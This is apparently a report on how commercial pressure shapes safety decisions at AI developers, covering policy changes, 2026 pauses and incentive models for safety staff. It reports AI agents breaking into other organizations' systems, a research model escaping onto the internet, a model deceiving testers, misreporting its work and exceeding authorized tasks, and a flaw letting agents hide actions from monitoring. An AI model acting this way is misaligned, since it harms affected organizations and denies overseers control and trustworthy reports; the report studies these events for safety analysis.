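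Anthropic gave three reasons of its own. First, its tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, while laboratory trials take so long that a more powerful model is available before they end. Second, governments have moved slowly on AI safety, and American politics has shifted towards competitiveness. Third, a single company may be unable to implement some of the strongest protections. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as "currently not possible".

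That last reason does not by itself justify dropping a pledge to pause, because a company that could not build the protection was supposed to stop. It counts against the pledge only if stopping would do too much damage. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic argues that if it paused, it would fall behind less responsible developers and lose its ability to do safety research. Falling behind would also reduce its revenue. Because the commercial and safety motives lead to the same decision, the public evidence cannot show which mattered more.

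The timing adds to the suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. A company might make such a change because a rule was about to become burdensome, or because experience had shown that the rule was badly written. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not abandoned the analysis.

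The old policy may also have affected how Anthropic assessed the evidence. GovAI points out that declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Risk evaluators working under such a rule know that their findings could stop the company's main product.

It is unclear how much protection the public lost. Since its second version, in October 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's writers already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to try to match a rival's stronger ones where the cost was comparable. They first reacted rather negatively, but came to think that an honest statement of the company's constraints was better than a promise it would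 not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is more critical and argues that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with whatever arguments it finds reasonable at the time.

Among the cases where commercial pressure seems to have outweighed safety, this one has the clearest link between the pressure and the decision, because people at Anthropic openly cited competitors. But the decision was to change a rule, and it does not show that Anthropic released a particular model that the old rule would have stopped.

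### Pauses and cancelled releases in 2026

In the second half of 2026 developers repeatedly chose to wait, mostly after their own models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organizations. It dates a similar incident involving Meta's Muse model to 5 August.

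| Decision | Date | What came before it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments | August | Claude's intrusions at three organizations | Several weeks for the environments |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Made public in September | Muse's intrusion at another company, if the delay came after it | Not known |
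| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September | A research model's escape onto the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Poor results in internal tests, after incidents with other models | No release |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused training aimed at preparing models for deployment. Anthropic described its own measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both companies were responding to harm that had already happened. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had mentioned a delay to a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but his remark leaves unclear whether the delay came before or after the August incident.

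OpenAI's September pause also followed a failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

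The September pause hurt OpenAI in a close race, but another intrusion would have hurt it too. The company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. After a public failure, safety and commercial interest may both have favored a pause, so the decision does not show that safety outweighed commercial interest.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't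 quite meet the bar". OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference, which was an awkward time to cancel a product.

In this case, OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had access to the model. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so the evidence apparently reached the executives and changed what they did. No special safety bonus is known to have been involved.

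Even so, commercial reasons could have led to the same choice. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is a poor product, and business customers would soon notice. Waiting also hurt OpenAI's business less than it might seem, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and told reporters that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The decision is therefore a weaker test of OpenAI's safety process than one about a model that customers would love and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

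Anthropic's delay in November is the only one in the table that a developer explicitly described as unprompted. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

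Some headlines described the six weeks as a delay to a release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a later start to training. It also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and said he could extend the postponement if he was not satisfied by January.

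Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, so investors did not seem to mind it. One day's price movement has many possible causes, but a delay does not always hurt shareholders, or staff who own shares. Investors may have valued a lower risk of accidents, or thought that Anthropic could wait without much harm to its business.

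Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that President Trump alluded to ulterior motives when executives called for slower development in September 2026. Some critics thought OpenAI and Anthropic were waiting to go public for financial reasons, not safety. That theory does not explain Anthropic's November delay, which the company announced 11 days after its shares began trading. A wish to look responsible to regulators and customers would explain it better, but the delay would still have added six weeks of safety work.

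In April Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it used that freedom for the delay in November. The pledge it had abandoned would have required a pause under stated conditions, even if executives no longer wanted one. Under the new policy, outsiders have to rely on executives continuing to be willing to pause.

### What insiders and companies say

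Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules but feared that the revenue would create strong incentives to override those rules later. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but that statement describes current practice and does not refute her warning about later decisions.

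Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter the same month. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter did not identify a release that Anthropic should have stopped, so it is evidence of how a senior member of the safety staff experienced the pressure, but only weak evidence that the pressure changed a decision.

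More people have since made similar claims, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two people familiar with the company for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and that "we remain true to our vision".

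Neither the accounts of employees who resign in protest nor the company's replies are enough to show whether commercial pressure affected a safety decision. Those who resign in protest are among the most worried, and colleagues who think the company behaves well have less reason to contact a journalist. Those who leave may also not know what executives weighed in the final decision. But they often give up valuable pay, and they have seen internal work that outsiders cannot. A company's spokesperson has an interest in defending the company, and a general statement of values does not address a specific complaint.

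Admissions by people still in charge deserve more weight. OpenAI had little to gain from explaining that it launched a model despite its testers' doubts. Amodei's remark about commercial pressure is less clearly against his own interest, because he added that Anthropic makes things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. Still, he confirmed the former employees' account that the pressure reaches the people who make decisions. Whether they gave in to it has to be judged separately for each decision.

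### Decisions that outsiders never see

A list of known cases cannot show how often commercial pressure overrides safety concerns. Outsiders learn of a bad release when users complain, a journalist investigates or someone resigns. They seldom hear about a release that an evaluator quietly stopped, because the product never reached users.

Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often executives overrule safety staff under commercial pressure. Suppose that safety staff at a hypothetical company raise 40 serious objections in a year, and executives accept 30 and overrule 10. Two of the overruled objections become public after something goes wrong, and one of the accepted objections becomes public because customers were already waiting for the product. Outsiders who know of only these three cases might conclude that executives overrule two thirds of serious objections, when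 the true figure is a quarter.

In general, the share of overruled objections among the cases that outsiders know about is:

*observed share = r · u / [r · u + (1 − r) · v]*

Here *r* is the true share of objections that executives overrule, *u* is the chance that an overruled objection becomes public, and *v* is the chance that an accepted one does. The observed share matches the true share only if *u* and *v* are equal. In the example, *u* is one in five and *v* is one in 30.

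The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the companies publicize 12 of the 30 objections they accepted, outsiders know of 14 cases, only two of which are overrulings. Executives then seem to overrule 14% of objections, although they have behaved exactly as before. Something similar may have happened in the second half of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face gave developers more reason to announce that they were being careful, so part of the rise in known pauses may reflect more announcements.

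OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update because the update failed in front of millions of people within days. If the model had been slightly less sycophantic, OpenAI could have overruled the same testers for the same reasons and had no reason to write about it. GPT-6.1 Astra's disappearance was newsworthy because the model had a planned launch date. A model that failed its tests six months before launch might have been dropped without anyone outside the company noticing.

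Anthropic's Risk Reports fill part of the gap, because the company must use them to explain why it went ahead with a model. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to redact, and a model it abandoned early may never appear in one. Outside evaluators with access to internal systems can find things a company has missed or not published. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

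To measure how often commercial pressure outweighs safety concerns, an outside reviewer would need a record of every serious objection and how executives responded, including cases where nothing went wrong. Even that record would omit objections that staff never raised because they expected to be overruled, and problems they never found because they ran out of time.

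## How pay divides effort between safety and other work

A bonus for safety work competes for employees' time with everything else their employer rewards. Many engineers at an AI developer both build products and protect them against misuse, and time spent on one task usually leaves less for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how employers should pay people who divide their time this way.

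"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not measure. Both could be right, because a bonus can increase total effort while moving effort towards whatever the employer measures. It can also lead to cheating. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her class answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

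### Product effort and safety effort

Suppose an employee chooses an amount of product effort, *e₁*, and an amount of safety effort, *e₂*. The employer pays *b₁* for each unit of product effort and *b₂* for each unit of safety effort. The work costs the employee:

*(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + g · e₁ · e₂*

Because of the squares, each extra hour is more tiring than the last. The number *g* measures how strongly the tasks compete. If *g* is 0, a long day of product work makes safety work no harder. If *g* is close to 1, both tasks draw on the same limited energy. This is a simple special case of the many kinds of cost that Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for.

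The employee adds effort of each kind until the pay for one more unit equals the cost of one more unit:

*b₁ = e₁ + g · e₂*

*b₂ = e₂ + g · e₁*

The first equation gives *e₁ = b₁ − g · e₂*. Putting that into the second and solving for safety effort gives:

*e₂ = (b₂ − g · b₁)/(1 − g²)*

The product bonus appears in this formula with a minus sign. If *g* and *b₂* are both 0.5, a product bonus of 0.5 gives a safety effort of 0.33. Raising the product bonus to 1 reduces safety effort to 0, even though the safety bonus stays the same.

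The employer can bring safety effort back to 0.33 by raising the safety bonus to 0.75 or by cutting the product bonus to 0.5. Raising the safety bonus leaves product effort at 0.83, while cutting the product bonus reduces it to 0.33, so the employer would prefer to raise the safety bonus if it can measure safety work well. Otherwise, its only option is to cut the product bonus.

The product bonus can be informal. If promotions go to people who ship popular features, engineers have the same reason to neglect safety. *b₂* also doesn't have to be money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it, so the 0.5 in the example could be the satisfaction an engineer gets from making a model safer.

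### Why a fixed salary can be the best contract

Earlier principal-agent theory could not easily explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home remodelling contracts, which rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though builders often finish late and the delay can badly disrupt the homeowner's life.

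They explain this with the example of a builder. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder is willing to work a normal day and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so on a fixed fee the builder follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed and the job is worthless. The fixed fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

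An engineer who has to finish a safety filter before a launch is in a similar position. The manager can see whether the filter is ready on time, but not how long the engineer spent looking for ways to bypass it, so a bonus for meeting the deadline gives the engineer a reason to stop looking.

The result is so extreme because the builder's hours are perfectly interchangeable. An engineer who takes pride in a robust filter would still look for weaknesses, though with less effort, if offered a small bonus for speed, as in the example where *g* is 0.5.

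Some evidence from other industries fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which used their own salespeople more often where they found individual sales hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A large sales bonus would give a manager a reason to neglect the long-term value of the business, which a franchisee owns and so has a reason to protect. The companies in these studies chose their own contracts, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

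### Noise and risk

A measured safety result depends partly on luck. Most people would accept somewhat lower average pay in return for certainty, so an employer who ties pay to a noisy measure has to raise total pay to compensate. For a single task with the same kind of cost, the bonus that leaves employer and employee best off together is:

*b = B/(1 + r · σ²)*

Here *B* is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, and *σ²* is the variance in the measured result due to luck. If *r · σ²* is 0, the best bonus for that unit of effort is the full *B*. If it is 1, the best bonus is half of *B*, and if it is 4, a fifth. A bonus based on the number of dangerous behaviours an evaluator finds should probably be fairly small, because that number depends partly on which model the evaluator is assigned.

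When an employee has two tasks, noise in the measure of one also lowers the best bonus for the other. The table applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula to the example. The assumptions are that each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer, that the employer measures product work perfectly, and that the employee gets satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of safety work on top of any bonus.

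| Noise in the safety measure (*r · σ²*) | Best product bonus | Best safety bonus | Product effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| No usable measure | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As the safety measure gets worse, the employer has to cut the safety bonus. The employer also cuts the product bonus, even though it still measures product work perfectly. If the employer left the product bonus at 1 in the last row, safety effort would fall to 0 and product effort would rise to 1. The combined gain to employer and employee, including the satisfaction from safety work, would then be 0.50 instead of 0.67.

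When the employer measures product work perfectly and has no measure of safety work, the best product bonus is:

*b₁ = B₁ − g · B₂*

*B₁* and *B₂* are the values of one more unit of product and safety effort. The formula applies as long as the employee does some of each. With *g* at 0.5, the product bonus should fall to zero if safety effort is worth twice as much as product effort. If safety effort is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a penalty for doing product work. Staff could avoid the penalty by doing less of the measurable work, so Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that it may be more practical to pay no bonus.

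These contracts are the best ones for the employer and the employee, but the public may need a different one. Suppose a developer would bear only a fifth of the harm that safety work prevents, and so values a unit of safety effort at 0.2 instead of 1. Its best contract would set the product bonus at 0.9, and safety effort would be only 0.07, about a fifth of what it would be if the developer counted all the harm.

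### Separate jobs or mixed ones

An employer can also change how tasks are divided among employees. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models has two identical employees and many small tasks. The best arrangement assigns each task to only one employee, because if both had bonuses for the same task, both would bear the risk that it is measured inaccurately. One employee gets the tasks that are easiest to measure and strong bonuses, while the other gets the tasks that are hardest to measure, weaker bonuses and a lighter workload.

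Whether this helps with safety depends on how strongly the tasks compete. The next table compares two specialists with two employees who each do both jobs. It again assumes that nobody can measure safety effort and that staff get satisfaction worth 0.5 per unit from it. Employees who do both jobs each get a product bonus of 0.5, the product specialist gets a bonus of 1, and the safety specialist gets a fixed salary.

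| Arrangement | Total product effort | Total safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two mixed jobs, *g* = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two mixed jobs, *g* = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two separate jobs | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Separation reduces safety effort by about a quarter when *g* is 0.5, because people tire less quickly when they vary their work. When *g* is 0.9, separation nearly doubles product effort with almost no loss of safety effort. At that value, a small increase in the product bonus for mixed jobs, from 0.50 to 0.56, would end safety effort in those jobs.

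This favors having risk evaluators who do no product work. Testing a finished model for dangerous skills is fairly easy to separate from building it. Protection work is harder to separate, because an engineer writing a filter is also deciding how carefully to handle unusual cases. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about factories, where a worker can always trade quality for speed. They warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split tasks.

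It also treats one person's attention as a perfect substitute for another's. In safety testing, a second evaluator may find something the first would never have thought of, so a developer may have good reason to give two people the same task.

An employer can also use rules to keep people on work it cannot measure. Many offices forbid personal phone calls during working hours, since a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict side activities most where they have the most trouble measuring the main job. For a risk evaluator, the side activity might be helping a product team before a launch. Even if that help is valuable, a manager who cannot tell how thoroughly the evaluator tested the model may do better to forbid it until the tests are over.

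### What competition for talent does to bonuses

The discussion so far assumes that the employer can freely choose a low product bonus. In *Bonus Culture* (2013 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016), Bénabou and Tirole examine what happens when employers compete for the best workers. In their model, employers cannot see which workers are talented, and part of the job, such as long-term investment, risk management or cooperation, is hard to reward directly.

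A bonus helps an employer attract talented people because they expect to earn more from it. Suppose a talented engineer produces four measured units of product work a year and an ordinary engineer produces two. One company pays $300,000 plus $50,000 per unit, so the talented engineer earns $500,000 and the ordinary one $400,000. A rival offers $200,000 plus $100,000 per unit. The ordinary engineer would still earn $400,000 there, but the talented one would earn $600,000 and so has a reason to move.

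The first company could keep its talented engineers by raising everyone's salary by $100,000, but then it would also pay its ordinary engineers more. Raising the bonus is cheaper, so both companies end up offering large bonuses. In the two-task example, raising the product bonus from 0.5 to 1 reduced safety effort to zero.

In the model, total welfare first rises and then falls as competition between employers increases. An employer with little competition keeps bonuses for less skilled workers too weak, because this helps it hold down pay. Some competition corrects this. As competition grows fiercer, employers make bonuses for the most skilled workers too strong, which can do more damage than having a single employer.

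Competition for AI researchers is fierce. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in one month. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* reports that Meta offered top executives and researchers at other companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. OpenAI's stock-based pay was on track to reach 46% of revenue in 2025, compared with an average of about 6% at other large technology companies in the year before they went public.

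These figures show that total pay has risen steeply, but not that developers have tied more of it to measured product work. Employers can also judge famous researchers by their public papers and models, so they can offer them more money without using a bonus to identify them. Bénabou and Tirole's mechanism probably matters more for the many engineers whose talent is harder to judge from outside.

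Anthropic has tried to resist part of this competition. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees because he thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The policy did not obviously drive people away. TechRepublic cites May 2025 research that found 80% of Anthropic employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But Anthropic's shares were also becoming very valuable, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the retention was due to money.

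A developer that cuts product bonuses when its competitors don't risks losing the people who score best on measured work. If all developers cut them together, those people gain nothing by moving to a competitor. Bénabou and Tirole find that bonus caps and income taxes can help restore the balance of effort between tasks, though they may create new distortions, for example if employers move the money into rewards that a cap does not cover.

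### Staff who care about the mission

Some people take safety jobs because they want AI development to go well. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and incentives with motivated agents*, show why an employer can offer such people a weaker bonus. In a simple version of their model, a worker's effort *e* is the chance that a project succeeds, and effort costs the worker *e²/2*. Success is worth *π* to the employer and *θ* to the worker, who also gets a bonus *b* for it. The worker therefore chooses:

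*e = b + θ*

The employer earns *π − b* from each success. If no other employer forces its hand, it maximizes *(π − b) · (b + θ)*, and its best bonus is:

*b = (π − θ)/2*

If *π* is 1, a worker who doesn't care about the project (*θ* = 0) gets a bonus of 0.5 and succeeds half the time. A worker with a *θ* of 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 70% of the time. The employer pays the bonus on every success, including those the second worker would have achieved without it, so a strong bonus for a motivated worker is largely wasted.

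The saving depends on the worker and the employer caring about the same thing. An evaluator who cares about safety but no longer trusts the company may get little satisfaction from helping it succeed. Besley and Ghatak also warn that an organization full of people who share its mission may resist change. A company's mission can motivate product work as well as safety testing, because employees may believe that a careful developer must stay ahead of careless ones.

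High pay makes it harder for employers who rely on motivation to find people who have it. One unnamed source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new recruits joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that one applicant remembered being asked in the company's culture interview how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A former employee said that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which may be why other applicants remember a milder question about revenue.

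An interview answer is weak evidence of motivation because candidates who want the money can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Accepting much lower pay would be better evidence, but joining Anthropic stopped being a financial sacrifice long ago. Fore's *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the public offering price. A few very large holdings pull this average up. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites one outside estimate that roughly 2,800 current and former employees would have at least $1 million in vested equity.

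The company has also grown quickly, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four fifths of its staff by then had joined after the start of 2025. Many of these recruits may care as much about safety as the founders do, but their decision to join is weaker evidence of that, because they could expect to become rich.

Small bonuses may also do little to motivate very wealthy employees. An evaluator with $40 million in shares has little reason to work a weekend for a $5,000 bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves this out, since its employees value an extra dollar equally at every level of wealth. At a developer with many rich employees, interest in the work may therefore motivate careful testing more than any bonus the company could reasonably pay.

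Amodei has tried to use competition for staff to push other companies toward safer practices. Fore reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He says that after several people explain this to a company, it often creates a team to do the same thing. This is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the company others copy. But if he is right, staff who care about safety can influence companies whose offers they decline.

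### Whether bonuses weaken motivation

Besley and Ghatak assume that a worker cares about the mission equally with or without a bonus, but many psychologists think money can displace the original motive, an effect known as *crowding out*. An engineer who searched for weaknesses out of concern might, once offered a bonus, come to see each one as something to sell.

In Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), a tiny payment for each correct answer reduced students' effort, while a larger one increased it. The students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who received only a fixed fee got about 28 right on average, compared with 23 for those also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer and about 34 for those promised one or three shekels.

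Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that people who had received an expected reward for an interesting task were generally less willing to continue it afterwards in their free time. This suggests that rewards can crowd out people's own interest in a task, but many of the experiments used short tasks such as puzzles, and employers normally keep paying.

The best-known evidence in favor of performance pay is Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), which studied a company that replaced car windshields and switched from hourly wages to pay per windshield. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from existing workers doing more, and much of the rest from changes in who joined or stayed. The company could easily count windshields and trace a faulty one to the person who had fitted it, but safety testing offers neither advantage.

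Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) reviewed four decades of research and found that incentives predicted the quantity of people's work better than their interest in it did, but interest better predicted the quality. This fits the multitask model and suggests that a bonus would be more likely to get an evaluator to run more tests than to think of better ones.

Researchers have also tested whether higher pay attracts less public-spirited applicants, with conflicting results. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) varied the advertised salary for government jobs in Mexico. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, who showed no sign of being less committed to public service. Deserranno (2019) varied the expected earnings in advertisements for community health workers in Uganda, and the higher figure discouraged the most public-spirited people from applying. The health job was new, and applicants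 seem to have taken the high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. Pay in both studies was far lower than at AI developers.

Crowding out matters most when a bonus is small. In the earlier example with a product bonus of 0.5, no safety bonus and satisfaction worth 0.5 per unit of safety effort, safety effort is 0.33. If any safety bonus, however small, reduces that satisfaction to 0.2, a bonus of 0.2 brings the total reward for safety to only 0.4, and safety effort falls to 0.20. A bonus of 0.5 brings the total to 0.7, and safety effort rises to 0.60. An employer who has no measure good enough to support a large safety bonus may therefore do better to offer no safety bonus.

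### Contracts between users and developers

*A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) also models the relationship between an AI developer and its customers, with the user as the principal and the developer as the agent. The developer chooses a high or low level of *ethical alignment*, which is the work it puts into making the system follow ethical principles. High alignment benefits the user more on average but costs the developer more.

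Suppose high alignment gives the user an average benefit of $10 million and costs the developer $3 million, while low alignment gives an average benefit of $6 million and costs $1 million. The developer needs a profit of at least $1 million to take part. If the user can see which level the developer has chosen, the two can agree on high alignment for a fixed payment of $4 million, which leaves the user with an average of $6 million. If the developer dislikes risk, a fixed payment is the only optimal contract, because the user then bears all the uncertainty.

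If the user cannot see the level of alignment, the developer could take the $4 million, choose low alignment and make a profit of $3 million. Yoo and Giannetti solve this by having the developer keep the whole benefit and pay the user a fixed sum, here $6 million. The developer then earns $1 million with high alignment and loses $1 million with low alignment, so it chooses high alignment. The user still gets $6 million, the same as if they could see the level.

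This works only if the developer doesn't mind risk and the two sides can measure the benefit well enough to write it into a contract. The benefit includes only what happens to the user, so the contract would still give the developer no reason to prevent harm to anyone else. Yoo and Giannetti acknowledge that they assume fully rational developers and leave out social pressure. They suggest that later work include several principals at once.

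They also treat the developer as a single decision-maker, although its executives still have to get engineers to do the work. A customer who pays more for a well-aligned model can affect those engineers by making safety effort more valuable to the company. In the example where nobody can measure safety effort, raising its value to the developer from 1 to 1.2 lowers the best product bonus from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises safety effort from 0.33 to 0.40. That gain depends on executives cutting the product bonus when rivals may be raising theirs.

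## Why staff may hold back bad news and what it costs to change that

A bonus for effort can get an evaluator to look for dangers, but an evaluator who finds one still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose an evaluator gets a new model to write a working attack on a power company's network, and nobody else sees the result. The work is done, so the bonus no longer affects the decision. The evaluator compares the consequences of reporting the result with those of staying silent.

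Silence would do little damage if executives treated it as a sign of bad results. Economic theory predicts that they should, because they know evaluators like to share good results. An evaluator with a mildly bad result would then report it to avoid being suspected of hiding something worse, and only the worst results would stay hidden. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* tested this prediction in laboratory experiments with a simple two-person game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld less favorable information, and receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Executives at AI developers get little such feedback, because most hidden weaknesses never cause a visible failure, and they may not even know that there was a result to ask for.

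### The price of a warning

Suppose the evaluator holds $1.5 million in company shares, and a report that delays the release would cut the share price by 10%. Reporting then costs the evaluator $150,000. The developer offers a bonus for each danger that a second team confirms, but dangerous behavior can be hard to reproduce, and the second team confirms a true finding only half the time. Reporting pays if:

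*p · R > L*

Here *p* is the chance of confirmation, *R* is the bonus and *L* is the loss on the shares. With *p* at one half, the bonus has to reach $300,000 to cover the loss, which is 60 times the $5,000 bonus in the earlier example of a performance-linked contract.

A bonus this large might tempt an evaluator to report a danger that isn't there, but the evaluator would lose money on average if the second team wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. Each false alarm would bring in $30,000 on average and cost $150,000. The bonus would have to exceed $1.5 million for false alarms to be profitable.

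The shares deter false alarms only because their price falls as soon as the evaluator reports a problem, whether or not the second team agrees. If the price fell only after the second team confirmed the report, a $150,000 bonus would cover the evaluator's loss, but any larger bonus would also make a false alarm worth trying.

The shares also deter honest warnings from evaluators who are unsure. An evaluator who thinks a warning has a 30% chance of being confirmed can expect $90,000 from the bonus but loses $150,000 on the shares, so staying silent pays better. The bonus would have to reach $500,000 to offset the loss. Many serious warnings probably begin as doubtful ones, and a 30% chance of a catastrophic flaw can easily justify a delay.

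An evaluator without shares loses nothing by reporting, so a small bonus is enough to encourage it. But a $10,000 bonus is then worth an average of $5,000 for a true finding and $1,000 for a false alarm, so the evaluator profits from reporting either. The developer needs another way to deter false alarms, such as a penalty for findings that the second team cannot confirm. A penalty just above $1,111 makes a false alarm unprofitable and still leaves about $4,400 for a true finding. If the developer raises the penalty to $10,000, evaluators will again report only findings that they think are more likely than not to be confirmed. With a fixed salary and no bonus, the evaluator gains nothing from a false alarm or from silence, which is one reason to pay evaluators in cash.

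The 10% fall is an assumption, and a smaller fall would require a smaller bonus. The evaluator may also expect the danger to come out anyway. If there is a 40% chance that it will, and the share price would then fall by the same amount, silence saves the evaluator only $90,000 on average and the necessary bonus drops to $180,000. But members of the second team probably own shares too. If that makes them reluctant to confirm findings, and the chance of confirmation falls to a quarter, the bonus has to double from $300,000 to $600,000.

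The calculation also leaves out professional pride. An evaluator who would give up $100,000 rather than hide a danger needs a bonus of only $100,000 to cover the rest of the loss. Some evaluators would report without any bonus, so paying them $300,000 would be a waste, but the developer may not know who they are.

### Warnings that can stop a project

Protection engineers often have to report bad news about their own work. Levitt and Snyder (1997) model this situation in *Is no news bad news?*. An employee chooses high or low effort on a project, then privately learns its chance of success. The employee reports this chance to the employer, who cancels the project or lets it continue. If it continues, everyone eventually sees whether it succeeded. The employer cannot push pay below a fixed minimum, so it cannot impose heavy fines for failure.

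The best contract pays most for a success, less for a project that the employer cancels after a warning, and least for a failure that the employee did not warn about. An employee who admits that a project is going badly therefore earns more than one who stays silent and fails. The payment for a warning must also be low enough that employees don't give up promising projects to collect it.

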